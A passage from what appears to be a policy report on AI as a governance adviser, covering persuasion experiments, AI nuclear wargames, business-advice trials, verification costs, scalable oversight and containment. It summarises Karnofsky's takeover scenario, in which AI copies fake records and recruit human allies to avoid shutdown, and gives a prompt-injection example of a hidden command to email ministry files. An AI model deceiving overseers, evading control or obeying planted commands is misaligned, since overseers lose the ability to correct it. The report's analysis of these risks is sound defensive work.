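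Negotiators also have to change minds, including those of voters and parliaments at home. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade people better than experts can. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that discussed a neutral topic. In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that usually lasted about 14 minutes.

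The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion relative to the neutral conversation, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

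The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After this coaching their effect was one point larger, a difference that could have been chance, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

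The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the limits in place, the estimated difference between them was zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points.

So the advantage came from volume and speed. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked the effect on opinion. The failure of coaching also fits this explanation. Debaters made 54% more claims after coaching, which should add about 1.6 points if tripling the claims adds about four. They gained one point, with a margin of error that includes 1.6.

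The experiment held people back by not letting them paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, so a campaign office with ready answers might close part of the gap. It also tested only text conversations between strangers, so no one had the advantage of a diplomat who has known her counterpart for ten years. Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited.

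### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not outdo trained humans applies only to persuading people to act against their own self-interest. The first three experiments do not test this prediction, because changing an answer on a survey requires no sacrifice.

The fourth experiment comes closer. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to the AI or to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the neutral conversation, the AI raised the average gift by about 21p and the fundraisers by about 7p. The experiment used only one of the models from the earlier experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, with instructions to explain what a donation would achieve. The researchers did not repeat the test with slower replies, so speed may not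 explain this result as well as it explains the others.

This still doesn't refute the prediction, because a person who gives up to £1 to a children's charity loses very little and may be glad to have done it. To test the prediction directly, researchers would have to talk people into something that really harmed them, such as sending their savings to a fraudster, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it.

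The prediction rested on the idea that people are already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. The result weakens that idea, because the AI moved opinion about 55% further than elite debaters did. But the human limit it exceeded was writing speed, and there is no sign that it found arguments beyond human ability.

Most of the effect also faded. When the researchers followed up, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A single conversation is therefore not enough to sustain the decades of public support that some treaties need.

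### A persuasive mediator

A human mediator often has to convince each side that a compromise is better than it looks, and AI could do this for forty delegations at once. In one experiment, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. Such persuasion could save a good agreement that governments would otherwise reject out of habit or suspicion.

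The same skill could get a bad agreement signed. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and that people were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader had made more false claims. The effect fades, but that would be little protection, because a minister who changed her mind back after ten months would already have signed the agreement.

It would probably be safer for a ministry to let its AI adviser write at length, and have an official who has not spoken to it check its claims before the minister decides, than to limit the adviser to short, slow messages. In the experiment, those limits cut the AI's effect on opinion by about 30%, but it was still as persuasive as a coached debater. They would also deprive officials of useful detail.

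## Strategic advice: crisis simulations and field trials

Before a minister acts on an AI's recommendation, she needs to know whether it is good, which is harder to measure than how well the AI predicts or persuades. Most researchers who have studied this put AI models in charge of imaginary countries during a crisis. A few have given AI advice to real businesses and followed the results.

### The first crisis simulations

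*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated a world of eight countries, all run by copies of the same model. On each of 14 turns, every country chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and a separate model, GPT-3.5, described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations (a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 150 simulations.

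They gave each action a severity score:

| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Keeping the status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated by a statistically significant amount over the 14 turns. In the calm world, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of its actions there, while GPT-4 never used violence. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training chose nuclear strikes about 7% of the time.

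The score can mislead, because five non-violent escalations count as much as one nuclear strike. In the calm world, GPT-4's average score was more than twice that of Meta's Llama-2-Chat, although Llama-2-Chat occasionally used nuclear weapons. This was largely because GPT-4 took roughly three times as many actions.

In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised an American president during an imaginary crisis near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated teams of experts, with 80 games for each set-up. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number of such actions was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

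The oldest and weakest model behaved most like the experts. It was also more likely than the other two to fire on Chinese vessels, and it fired more often when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The simulated players also varied less than humans do, since teams of "pacifists" acted much like teams of "aggressive sociopaths". These models are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about a current adviser, but the comparison shows that resembling experts is not the same as giving good advice.

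### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed recent study is Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, and accidents occasionally made a move more severe than the model had intended.

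The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each model also played one game against itself, which the table leaves out.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 12 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95%). The exception was a game GPT-5.2 played against itself. There were three full strategic nuclear attacks, but in two of them the model had chosen a less extreme move and an accident made it more severe. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves, so threats rarely worked.

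GPT-5.2 was so restrained in games without a deadline that its opponents learned they could safely push it. With a deadline, it struck before time ran out. In one such game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier threat, and Claude took this as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. Claude's prediction fitted GPT-5.2's past behaviour well, but the deadline changed that behaviour. An AI adviser with a good record in routine diplomacy could fail in a crisis for the same reason.

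Although the sample is small, if deadlines made no difference, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall in its eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. The change is probably real, but Payne notes that the deadline games also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed.

Unlike an escalation score, a win rate measures a kind of skill. But the rules of a game determine what counts as winning, and in this one a leader could win disputed territory by using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 lost games through restraint that a real government might well prefer. No people took part, so the results can't show whether any of the models was a better strategist than a human.

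### Different rules, different behaviour

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation in their own game about two nuclear powers with a border dispute. But their AI players, which set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, avoided war. They avoided it again after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms.

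League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from a game's objectives. Others blame the models' training, which includes a lot of writing on deterrence and coercion. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say their results can't separate the two explanations. If they are right about objectives, a minister could get very different advice just by describing her goal differently.

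*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) also found gentler behaviour. Six recent models received the same briefings and options as groups of graduate students in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and an American wildfire. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to stability and cooperation and used little adversarial reasoning, although a version of GPT-5.2 took part in both this study and Payne's tournament.

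In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25–54% of cases. In the second, after the situation had developed, agreement fell to 16–33%. The students had three to six options for each decision, so random picks would have matched theirs about 17–33% of the time. By the second round, there is therefore little sign that the models and the students were reasoning alike. Solopova and colleagues point out that agreement with people doesn't make a choice strategically sound.

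The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, used a questionnaire instead of games. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) contains 66,473 questions, each with two or three possible answers. They were produced by changing the countries involved in 400 expert-written scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Of the seven models tested, Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. A later version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), covers eight models, but most date from 2024.

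CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. Swapping the countries can expose a possible fault even when nobody knows the right answer. If the facts stay the same and the advice changes with the name, officials should ask why. There may be a good reason, since countries differ in their strength and their allies, but the model may also be repeating a stereotype from its training.

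### Tendencies without a right answer

None of these simulations can show whether the AI chose well. Jensen and colleagues say that their questions have no objectively correct answers, and Lamparth and colleagues designed their game so that no action was best.

Suppose the ministry's treaty on DNA machines is in force, a rival expels the inspectors, and the AI adviser recommends trade sanctions. Sanctions would be needless if the rival was about to let the inspectors back in, and too weak if it was building a weapon. Repeated simulations can show how often the model chooses sanctions, but not which of these situations the ministry is in.

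Giving the simulation an outcome doesn't solve the problem, because a person or a model has to decide what the outcome is. In the simulations by Rivera and colleagues, GPT-3.5 determined the outcomes. A brilliant plan could succeed only if GPT-3.5 predicted that it would, so a superhuman strategist might do no better than a player who had learned what GPT-3.5 tends to predict. Human referees would have a similar problem with any plan they couldn't understand.

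Simulations are more useful for finding bad advisers. If a model starts a nuclear war over a minor border dispute, a government can tell that it is a bad adviser without knowing what the best move was. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, accepts wargames as stress tests of this kind but argues that passing them does not show that a model is safe to rely on. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) similarly recommends games between models as an inexpensive way to generate hypotheses, which researchers must then test against history and human behaviour.

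### AI advice to Kenyan businesses

Business advice is easier to evaluate, because a firm's profits show within months whether it is doing better. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Half, chosen at random, could consult an AI adviser based on GPT-4 through WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide.

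Otis and colleagues could not detect any average effect on revenue or profits over five months. But when they looked at stronger and weaker businesses separately, they found that owners who had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15% from the AI, while those who had been doing badly did about 8% worse. If the groups were the same size, these effects would average out to a gain of about 3.5%, which is hard to tell from zero in a trial of this size.

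Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which advice they followed and how they carried it out. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) attributes the result to the owners' judgment.

This result challenges the case for scale. Good human mentors are expensive and scarce in Kenya, and the trial gave hundreds of owners constant access to an adviser at very little cost, yet the average business did not measurably improve. Five months may have been too short for some of the advice to take effect. But cheap advice seems to be worth much less to people who cannot tell good suggestions from bad ones, and a ministry with weak officials could have the same problem.

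A better adviser might help such users more, because fewer of its suggestions would be bad, or less, if its best ideas were so strange that only very good officials saw their merit. The Kenyan trial can't show which, since GPT-4 was not a superhuman strategist.

### Rating business strategies

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024) concluded in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making* that language models could generate and evaluate business strategies about as well as entrepreneurs and investors. They used material from a start-up competition and an accelerator, a programme that trains and funds new companies.

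*Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions* (Doshi, Bell and colleagues, 2025) compared several models' rankings of business plans with those of human experts. One study used 60 plans written by AI, and the other used 60 that people had entered in a competition. Individual AI evaluations were often inconsistent and biased. But when the researchers combined evaluations from different models and instructions, the rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

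Scale helps here because an unreliable judge that costs almost nothing can evaluate the same plan many times, and the combined result approaches expert quality. A ministry with 60 draft policies could rank them this way to decide which ones its best people should read first.

However, a study that scores AI by its agreement with experts cannot show that the AI is better than they are. Suppose that ten of the 60 plans will eventually succeed, and the experts' top ten includes four of them. An AI that picked all ten successful plans would match only four of the experts' picks, so it would score lower than an AI that got a perfect score by choosing the same ten plans as the experts, including the six that fail.

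### A machine-designed rule for sharing money

The closest thing to an AI policy that beat human designs comes from a much simpler setting, an online investment game. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster and colleagues gave players unequal amounts of money and had them decide how much to put into a common fund. The fund grew, and a rule determined how to share it out. One such rule was designed by an AI system, using reinforcement learning, to win the players' votes.

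A small example shows why the rule matters. Suppose one player has 10 coins, three others have 2 each, and the fund grows by 60%. If everyone gets an equal share of the fund, each coin a player puts in earns that player only 0.4 coins back, so selfish players keep their money. If players get back 1.6 coins for each one they put in, everyone has a reason to contribute, but when they all contribute everything, the rich player ends with 16 coins and the others with 3.2 each. A popular rule has to both encourage people to contribute and reduce the inequality.

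The AI's rule reduced the initial inequality, penalised players who contributed little, and won a majority vote against rules that people had designed. Any player could judge it by playing under both it and a human-designed rule, without having to trust the AI. In this respect it resembles a treaty clause that no diplomat would have thought of but every delegation likes, and differs from advice to follow a twenty-year plan, which people would have to take on trust.

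The game is still very different from a state. The system could practise on simulated players as often as needed, and a vote soon showed whether people liked the rule. Rich players couldn't move their money abroad, hire lobbyists or change the law. A finance ministry redesigning its taxes has to deal with all of these, and it may not learn whether the new system works until after the next election. The game suited a method that depends on trying far more rules than a government can.

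### What a decisive test would need

Payne cites earlier work in which an AI system reached superhuman play at a no-communication version of Diplomacy, a board game about rival European powers. A simulated world would be the cheapest place to test an AI adviser too. But as with the Freeciv tests of causal forecasts, success there would be only a first sign of real-world skill, and a convincing test needs real decisions with real outcomes.

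It would also need a lot of them. Suppose that half of all decisions turn out well when the best human teams give the advice. If a proportion *p*₁ succeeds with human advice and *p*₂ with AI advice, the number of decisions needed in each group is about:

7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

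| Success rate with human advice | Success rate with AI advice | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |
| 50% | 60% | about 380 |
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |

No foreign ministry makes 1,560 major decisions, let alone 3,120. Small firms or town councils could supply enough cases, but a trial with that many would be almost five times the size of the Kenyan one. The Kenyan results also suggest that many participants would ignore good advice or carry it out badly. If they acted on the advice only half the time, and it made no difference otherwise, the gain would shrink from 5 percentage points to 2.5, and the trial would need four times as many decisions.

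The choice of comparison group matters just as much. If the AI beat an expert team that worked without AI, it might have won by reading more documents. To isolate superhuman judgment, the test needs to give the human team the same information, enough time, and as much human-level AI analysis as it can use. A similar check in the persuasion experiments limited the AI to a human debater's speed and length, and its lead disappeared.

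Competition between participants can also distort the result. Csaszar and colleagues expect AI's effect on firms to depend on competition. If an advised shop gains 5% by taking customers from an unadvised shop next door, which loses 5%, the trial will show a difference of about ten percentage points even though the two shops together gained nothing. Researchers could avoid this by giving every shop in a town the same kind of adviser and comparing towns, but then each town would count as roughly one case, so they would need far more shops.

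The long time horizon is probably the hardest part of testing strategic advice. Results that arrive within a year are weak evidence about a ten-year strategy, and they can be misleading. A council that spends heavily on flood defences will look worse after two years than one that spent nothing, and perhaps much better after the first serious flood. If the researchers wait ten years, the AI they tested will be obsolete, which is also a problem in long-range forecasting contests.

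It may be quicker to test only the cases where the AI and the best human team disagree. Before anyone acts, the human experts write down how likely they think each of the AI's plans is to succeed. If they give 20 unrelated plans a 20% chance each, they should expect about four successes. If those odds are right, nine or more plans would succeed only about one time in a hundred. So 20 plans could be enough to show that the AI had found something the experts had missed, provided the experts' odds were reliable on other plans and the experts had all the analysis they wanted.

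This test could detect a large advantage with few cases, but it requires somebody to carry out plans that the best available experts expect to fail. The owners in Barak and Edelman's "AI CEO" model are in the same position, because they have to follow a strategy that nobody can explain to them. A town council might try this with a bus timetable, which it can change back after a month, but a minister could not reasonably do so with a treaty meant to prevent a pandemic.

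## How capable a governance-support system must be

Few of a ministry's jobs require anyone to act on a plan that the best experts expect to fail. To find the capability requirement of each job, the ministry can ask five questions:

1. What exactly is the task? "Help with the treaty" is too broad, because it covers both translating a draft and deciding whether to sign it.
2. What limits the value of the work now? It may be labour, accuracy, ideas, access to evidence, trust between the parties or political will.
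3. At what level of ability would AI remove that limit?
4. Can a person check the output, and what does checking cost?
5. What else could a system with that ability do?

Sometimes no level of ability is enough. A better image analyst still couldn't see inside Iran's tunnels, and a better treaty draft won't persuade a government that doesn't want a treaty.

| Task | Main limit now | Ability that relieves it | How people can check | What else the system could do |
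|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation analysis | Labour | A general model from 2024 | Correct the themes, then sample the labels | Write convincing fake replies |
| Translation | Specialist labour | A draft of professional quality | Compare every clause with the original | Write persuasively in many languages |
| Compliance monitoring | Access, then accuracy | Very few false alarms on a narrow task | Investigate alarms and plant test violations | Help a cheat who obtains a copy |
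| Search for agreements | Labour, honest information, sometimes ideas | Competent analysis at scale, or more for a new kind of clause | Each government reads the proposed deal | Exploit what it knows about each side |
| Forecasting | Labour | A good professional forecaster | Score past forecasts, which takes years for distant events | Research rivals and predict their moves |
| Grand strategy | Foresight and will | Unknown, perhaps superhuman | Mostly by waiting for the results | Outmanoeuvre its own users |

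Much of the work behind a grand strategy, the last row of the table, is reading, forecasting and drafting options, which a less capable system can do. The rest is choosing between the options, and no test yet shows how capable a system must be to choose better than people do.

### How checking lowers the requirement

Suppose a correct compliance finding is worth $100 to the ministry, and acting on a wrong one costs it $10,000. Without checks, the system must be right more than 99% of the time to be worth using. If an official can check each finding for $30 and always recognises the wrong ones, a system that is right only 31% of the time is worth having. In general, if a correct output is worth *V*, a wrong one costs *L* and a check costs *c*, the minimum accuracy is:

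- without checks: *L* / (*V* + *L*)
- with reliable checks: *c* / *V*

When checking an output takes more effort than a correct output is worth, a ministry should either use a system it can trust without checking or leave the work to people.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build an economic model that similarly compares the cost of automating work with the cost of verifying it. Consultation analysis fits their "Safe Industrial Zone", where both costs are low. Work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where each organisation has reason to use unverified AI even though the hidden errors harm everyone. Long-range strategy is arguably already in this second zone, since current models can write a plausible ten-year plan in minutes.

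Catalini and colleagues also warn that automating junior work reduces the supply of people who can verify it later. The desk officers who read submissions today are the ministry's future specialists. If AI does all the reading, the ministry may have nobody in fifteen years who can tell when the AI has misread something. This prediction is theoretical, but the ministry could guard against it with little effort by having trainees read some submissions without AI and compare their notes with the system's.

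### Sampling bulk work

Human supervision becomes difficult when an AI agent works faster than a person can review, or outside the reviewer's expertise, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). The first problem comes with scale, and random sampling solves much of it. If an official checks 300 random labels and finds no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, whether the system produced a hundred thousand labels or a hundred million. Checking 300 labels takes about an hour and a half at the speed of Consult's reviewers.

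Sampling controls the average error, so it suits work where no single output matters much. A sample would probably miss a single falsified record, just as it would miss the engineer's letter about the safety valve. That risk is tolerable for consultation labels but not for treaty clauses, which a specialist has to read in full.

The official also has to do the checking properly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to AI systems that write software, points out that clicking "approve" takes much less effort than testing a change. In research it describes, people engaged more when verification took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It also cites a report that agents at Stripe, a payments company, produce more than 1,300 software changes a week. A human reviewer doesn't help if she sees too little, arrives too late, lacks the resources to check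 or has no authority to stop the work. A ministry could test its reviewers by adding known mistakes to their samples and counting how many they catch.

### Advice beyond the user's expertise

A larger sample doesn't help an official who can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges.

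*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only one adviser. When researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than in debates. With human advisers, many mistakes arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. A minister with a single AI adviser is in the same position as a judge in consultancy, so she should at least have another system argue against its recommendation.

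The same paper proposes conditions under which a person could rely on an AI's claims without understanding how the AI works. The person puts each claim through a series of checks. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. If these rates are 20% and 5%, a false claim survives one check at most 25% of the time, and five checks at most about one time in a thousand. The rates must hold regardless of what came earlier in the conversation, because the AI's answers can steer the person towards questions that are easy to pass.

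A ministry could measure these rates for a simple check, such as whether a statute contains the clause the AI cites. It can't measure them for predictions of whether a treaty will still be working in ten years, because it doesn't have hundreds of similar treaties with known results. It can check the facts in a strategy this way, but not the judgment that connects them.

The checker can sometimes be another AI, and not always a stronger one. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) tested whether one model could detect another's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, a model of the same size from a different family did as well as a substantially stronger one. On open-ended factual questions, stronger checkers did better, probably because they had learned facts that the first model had not. A ministry could therefore have a second company's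 model check its translations without buying a more powerful system. But Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence when both have the same blind spots. The cross-model experiments also tested only factual questions, not strategy.

AI can also help people do the checking themselves. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* cites an experiment in which AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, and suggests that AI could similarly help people check an AI mediator that combines thousands of opinions.

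A government that used scalable-oversight methods for important decisions would be among the first to do so. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production. It also reports no known research on how people can oversee very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments from automated AI research. Sampling works for labels because each label is independent of the others, but nobody has shown how to extend it to a large body of connected work.

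### Gans's model of credibility and authority

When officials can't check a strategy, they have to decide how much to trust the strategist. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) models this decision by extending van den Steen's theory, in which a strategy is the smallest set of choices that best guides all the others.

In the model, an organisation makes several linked decisions, each of them the job of one manager. Every decision has one correct option, which nobody knows for certain. The organisation earns more when the choices are correct and when they fit together. A strategist, human or AI, investigates one decision and forms a view, which can then take effect in two ways:

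- **Control:** the strategist's choice takes effect, and is correct with probability *s*.
- **Influence:** the manager follows the strategist's recommendation with probability *r*. Otherwise the manager relies on their own judgment, which is correct with probability *m*.

Leaving aside the fit between decisions, influence produces the correct choice with probability *rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*. The benefit of giving the strategist control is therefore:

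*s* − [*rs* + (1 − *r*)*m*] = (1 − *r*)(*s* − *m*)

Suppose an AI strategist is right 90% of the time and the managers 60%. If the managers follow its advice 80% of the time, giving it formal authority raises the chance of a correct choice from 84% to 90%. If they follow it only 20% of the time, the chance rises from 66% to 90%. Gans's main result is that formal authority adds less when the strategist is more credible. This also holds in his full formula, which includes the value of coordination, whenever the strategist's intervention is useful.

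Gans also presumes that AI is more accurate and more credible where data are plentiful. If so, AI would need the least authority where its analysis is best. He acknowledges that this presumption extrapolates from stereotypes about machines and people, and he describes the paper as a thought experiment.

In governance support, people keep the authority to decide, and (1 − *r*)(*s* − *m*) is what they lose by keeping it. With human-level analysis, *s* and *m* are about equal, so the loss is close to zero. It is largest with a superhuman strategist whose reasoning officials can't follow, because *s* is high and *r* is low. Officials would therefore be most tempted to hand over authority when they are least able to check the advice.

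A minister can't use the model to decide whether to give in to that temptation, because it assumes that the strategist's confidence matches its true chance of being right and that the strategist wants the organisation to succeed. A real ministry wouldn't know whether either assumption held. If the strategist in the second example were right only 50% of the time, control would reduce the chance of a correct choice from 58% to 50%, and the managers' scepticism would have been protecting the organisation. Managers' willingness to follow the advice doesn't prove that it is good either, since an AI can be about as persuasive with false claims as with true ones.

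### Human-level systems in large numbers

Even if a government avoids superhuman strategists and uses only systems whose work is human-level, those systems may not be safe. "Human-level" describes how well a system does one job, and the same system may be far better than people at another, such as finding weaknesses in software.

Large numbers can also give AIs power, as Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined an AI that could do only roughly what a person can do when working remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy would take 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used in training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for one year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces. The copies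 could earn money to rent more computers and run still more copies.

Karnofsky assumed for the sake of argument that the copies would work together against humanity, and left why they might do so for later essays. If they did, he thought they could win without being smarter than people. He argued that people might not be able to stop them by switching off the servers, because the copies could recruit human allies to rent other servers for them, or fake their records so that they appeared to be working normally.

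The estimate of 300 million copies depends on training taking vastly more computing power than running a copy. If running each copy took a hundred times as much computing power, there would be about three million. A workforce of 300 million would also be hard to organise, and nobody knows how much it could accomplish if it appeared suddenly. But the argument depends only on there being enough AIs to rival human institutions, which is possible under a wide range of assumptions.

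A ministry with ten thousand AI analysts has about one thirty-thousandth of the AI population Karnofsky describes. The larger danger is that forty governments and thousands of companies all rely on copies of the same model and so share its hidden faults. Much smaller groups can also do damage. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on an outside company's systems.

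### Strategic ability as the danger threshold

Some AI safety researchers think strategic ability is the threshold to watch. In their view, threats to human survival begin when AI agents can act in the real world about as effectively as the best groups of people, with the skills of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen. An AI might reach that point while remaining worse than people at many other things, so anyone relying on a general comparison with human ability could notice the danger too late. Their definition also includes resources, so a brilliant planner would have no strategic power if it were sealed inside a simulation, and very little if it ran on a laptop with no money.

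If they are right, a government that wants a superhuman grand strategist is asking for the ability that these researchers fear most.

The threshold is hard to locate, however, because it rises as people get better AI tools. An AI would have to be more capable to defeat a foreign ministry with good AI forecasters than to defeat the same ministry without them. People could in principle stay ahead this way for a long time. But an AI agent could probably use most of the same tools, so they may give people less of an advantage than they appear to.

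Karnofsky's argument fits this view better than it first seems to. Each of the copies he describes can plan about as well as a person, so hundreds of millions of them working together might out-plan any human group and cross the strategic threshold. This depends on each copy's ability to plan, so even a million copies of a program that only recognises casks of spent fuel could not cross it.

### Narrow and general systems

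Governance-support systems should arguably be narrow wherever possible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose systems as able to perform a variety of tasks rather than specialised for one function. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a narrow system is unlikely to have the broad knowledge it would need to escape human control, even if it is superhuman in its own field. It suggests that a safe general system could write the training data for narrow ones, leaving out subjects such as persuasion and hacking. One remaining risk is that several narrow agents with complementary skills might work together.

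For language work, though, the best systems are general. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) compared 60 translation systems, and professional annotators judged the output for half of the 30 language pairs. According to a co-author's slides (Dranch, 2025, *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*), Google's Gemini 2.5 won most often, and dedicated engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below large language models on every task. The contest covered material such as literary texts and speech, but not treaties. Treaties have stricter terminology, but translating them also requires understanding what a clause is about.

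One possible reason general systems do so well is that some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) tested this in *On the creation of narrow AI* by training small neural networks to say whether a chosen set of 16 binary digits contained an odd or even number of 1s. None of the 40 networks trained only on this task learned it within two billion examples. When the training also included four easier versions, each using four of the digits, 27 of 40 networks learned the full task. The result is consistent with the explanation, but Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and note that self-driving cars don't need to be trained on large amounts of text.

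The researchers also tried to make general models narrow by removing parts of them. In the small networks, different skills often shared the same parts, so a removed skill could partly return after a little retraining. An extra training step that pushed the networks to use fewer connections solved this in the example they examined closely. They also cut down a real language model and retrained it on computer code. This took less data than training a small model of the same quality from scratch, but they didn't test whether the model had lost its other abilities. A ministry that needs only a translator can't yet remove a leading model's other abilities, such as hacking, and be confident that they are gone.

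But the ministry could test a series of older and smaller general models on its own documents and use the weakest one that translates them well enough. Such a model would still be general, but it would be worse at planning and hacking than the latest ones, and people would have had longer to find its faults. A truly narrow system is already enough for monitoring by camera.

### Limits on access, memory and authority

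A ministry can also restrict what a general model can do by limiting the files and networks it can reach, what it retains between jobs, and the actions it can take without an official's approval. A system that sorts consultation replies needs only to read them and return a list of labels. If one reply contains a hidden command to email the ministry's files to a stranger, a system without email or access to other files can't carry it out. The command could at most corrupt some labels, which officials can detect by sampling.

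The usual objection to such restrictions is that confining a system enough to prevent harm also keeps it from being useful. How true this is depends on what the system is used for.

| | Consultation analysis | Forecasting | Grand strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access it needs | The replies | Public sources, read-only | The ministry's secrets and plans |
| Memory it needs | None between batches | Its past forecasts and their results | Years of confidential records |
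| Authority it needs | None | None | None formally, but officials may have to follow it on trust |

The restrictions barely hinder consultation analysis. A forecasting system needs information from the internet, and a live connection gives it more opportunities to do harm, but the ministry can supply copies of web pages instead. A system that advises on grand strategy would give poor advice without access to the ministry's secrets, and it could not follow a ten-year plan if its memory were erased each evening.

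The restrictions also have to hold against the model they confine. A weak model is unlikely to find a fault in the confining software, but one that is expert at breaking into computers might. AI companies and government institutes already use control techniques, which are meant to keep an AI from doing damage even if it is trying to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* notes that researchers have outlined how a developer could make the case that these techniques are sufficient for a powerful and possibly hostile model, but that nobody has yet demonstrated such a case. A ministry can therefore rely on restrictions more when it uses a modest model for a modest job than when it uses a superhuman one for strategy work that requires access to its secrets.
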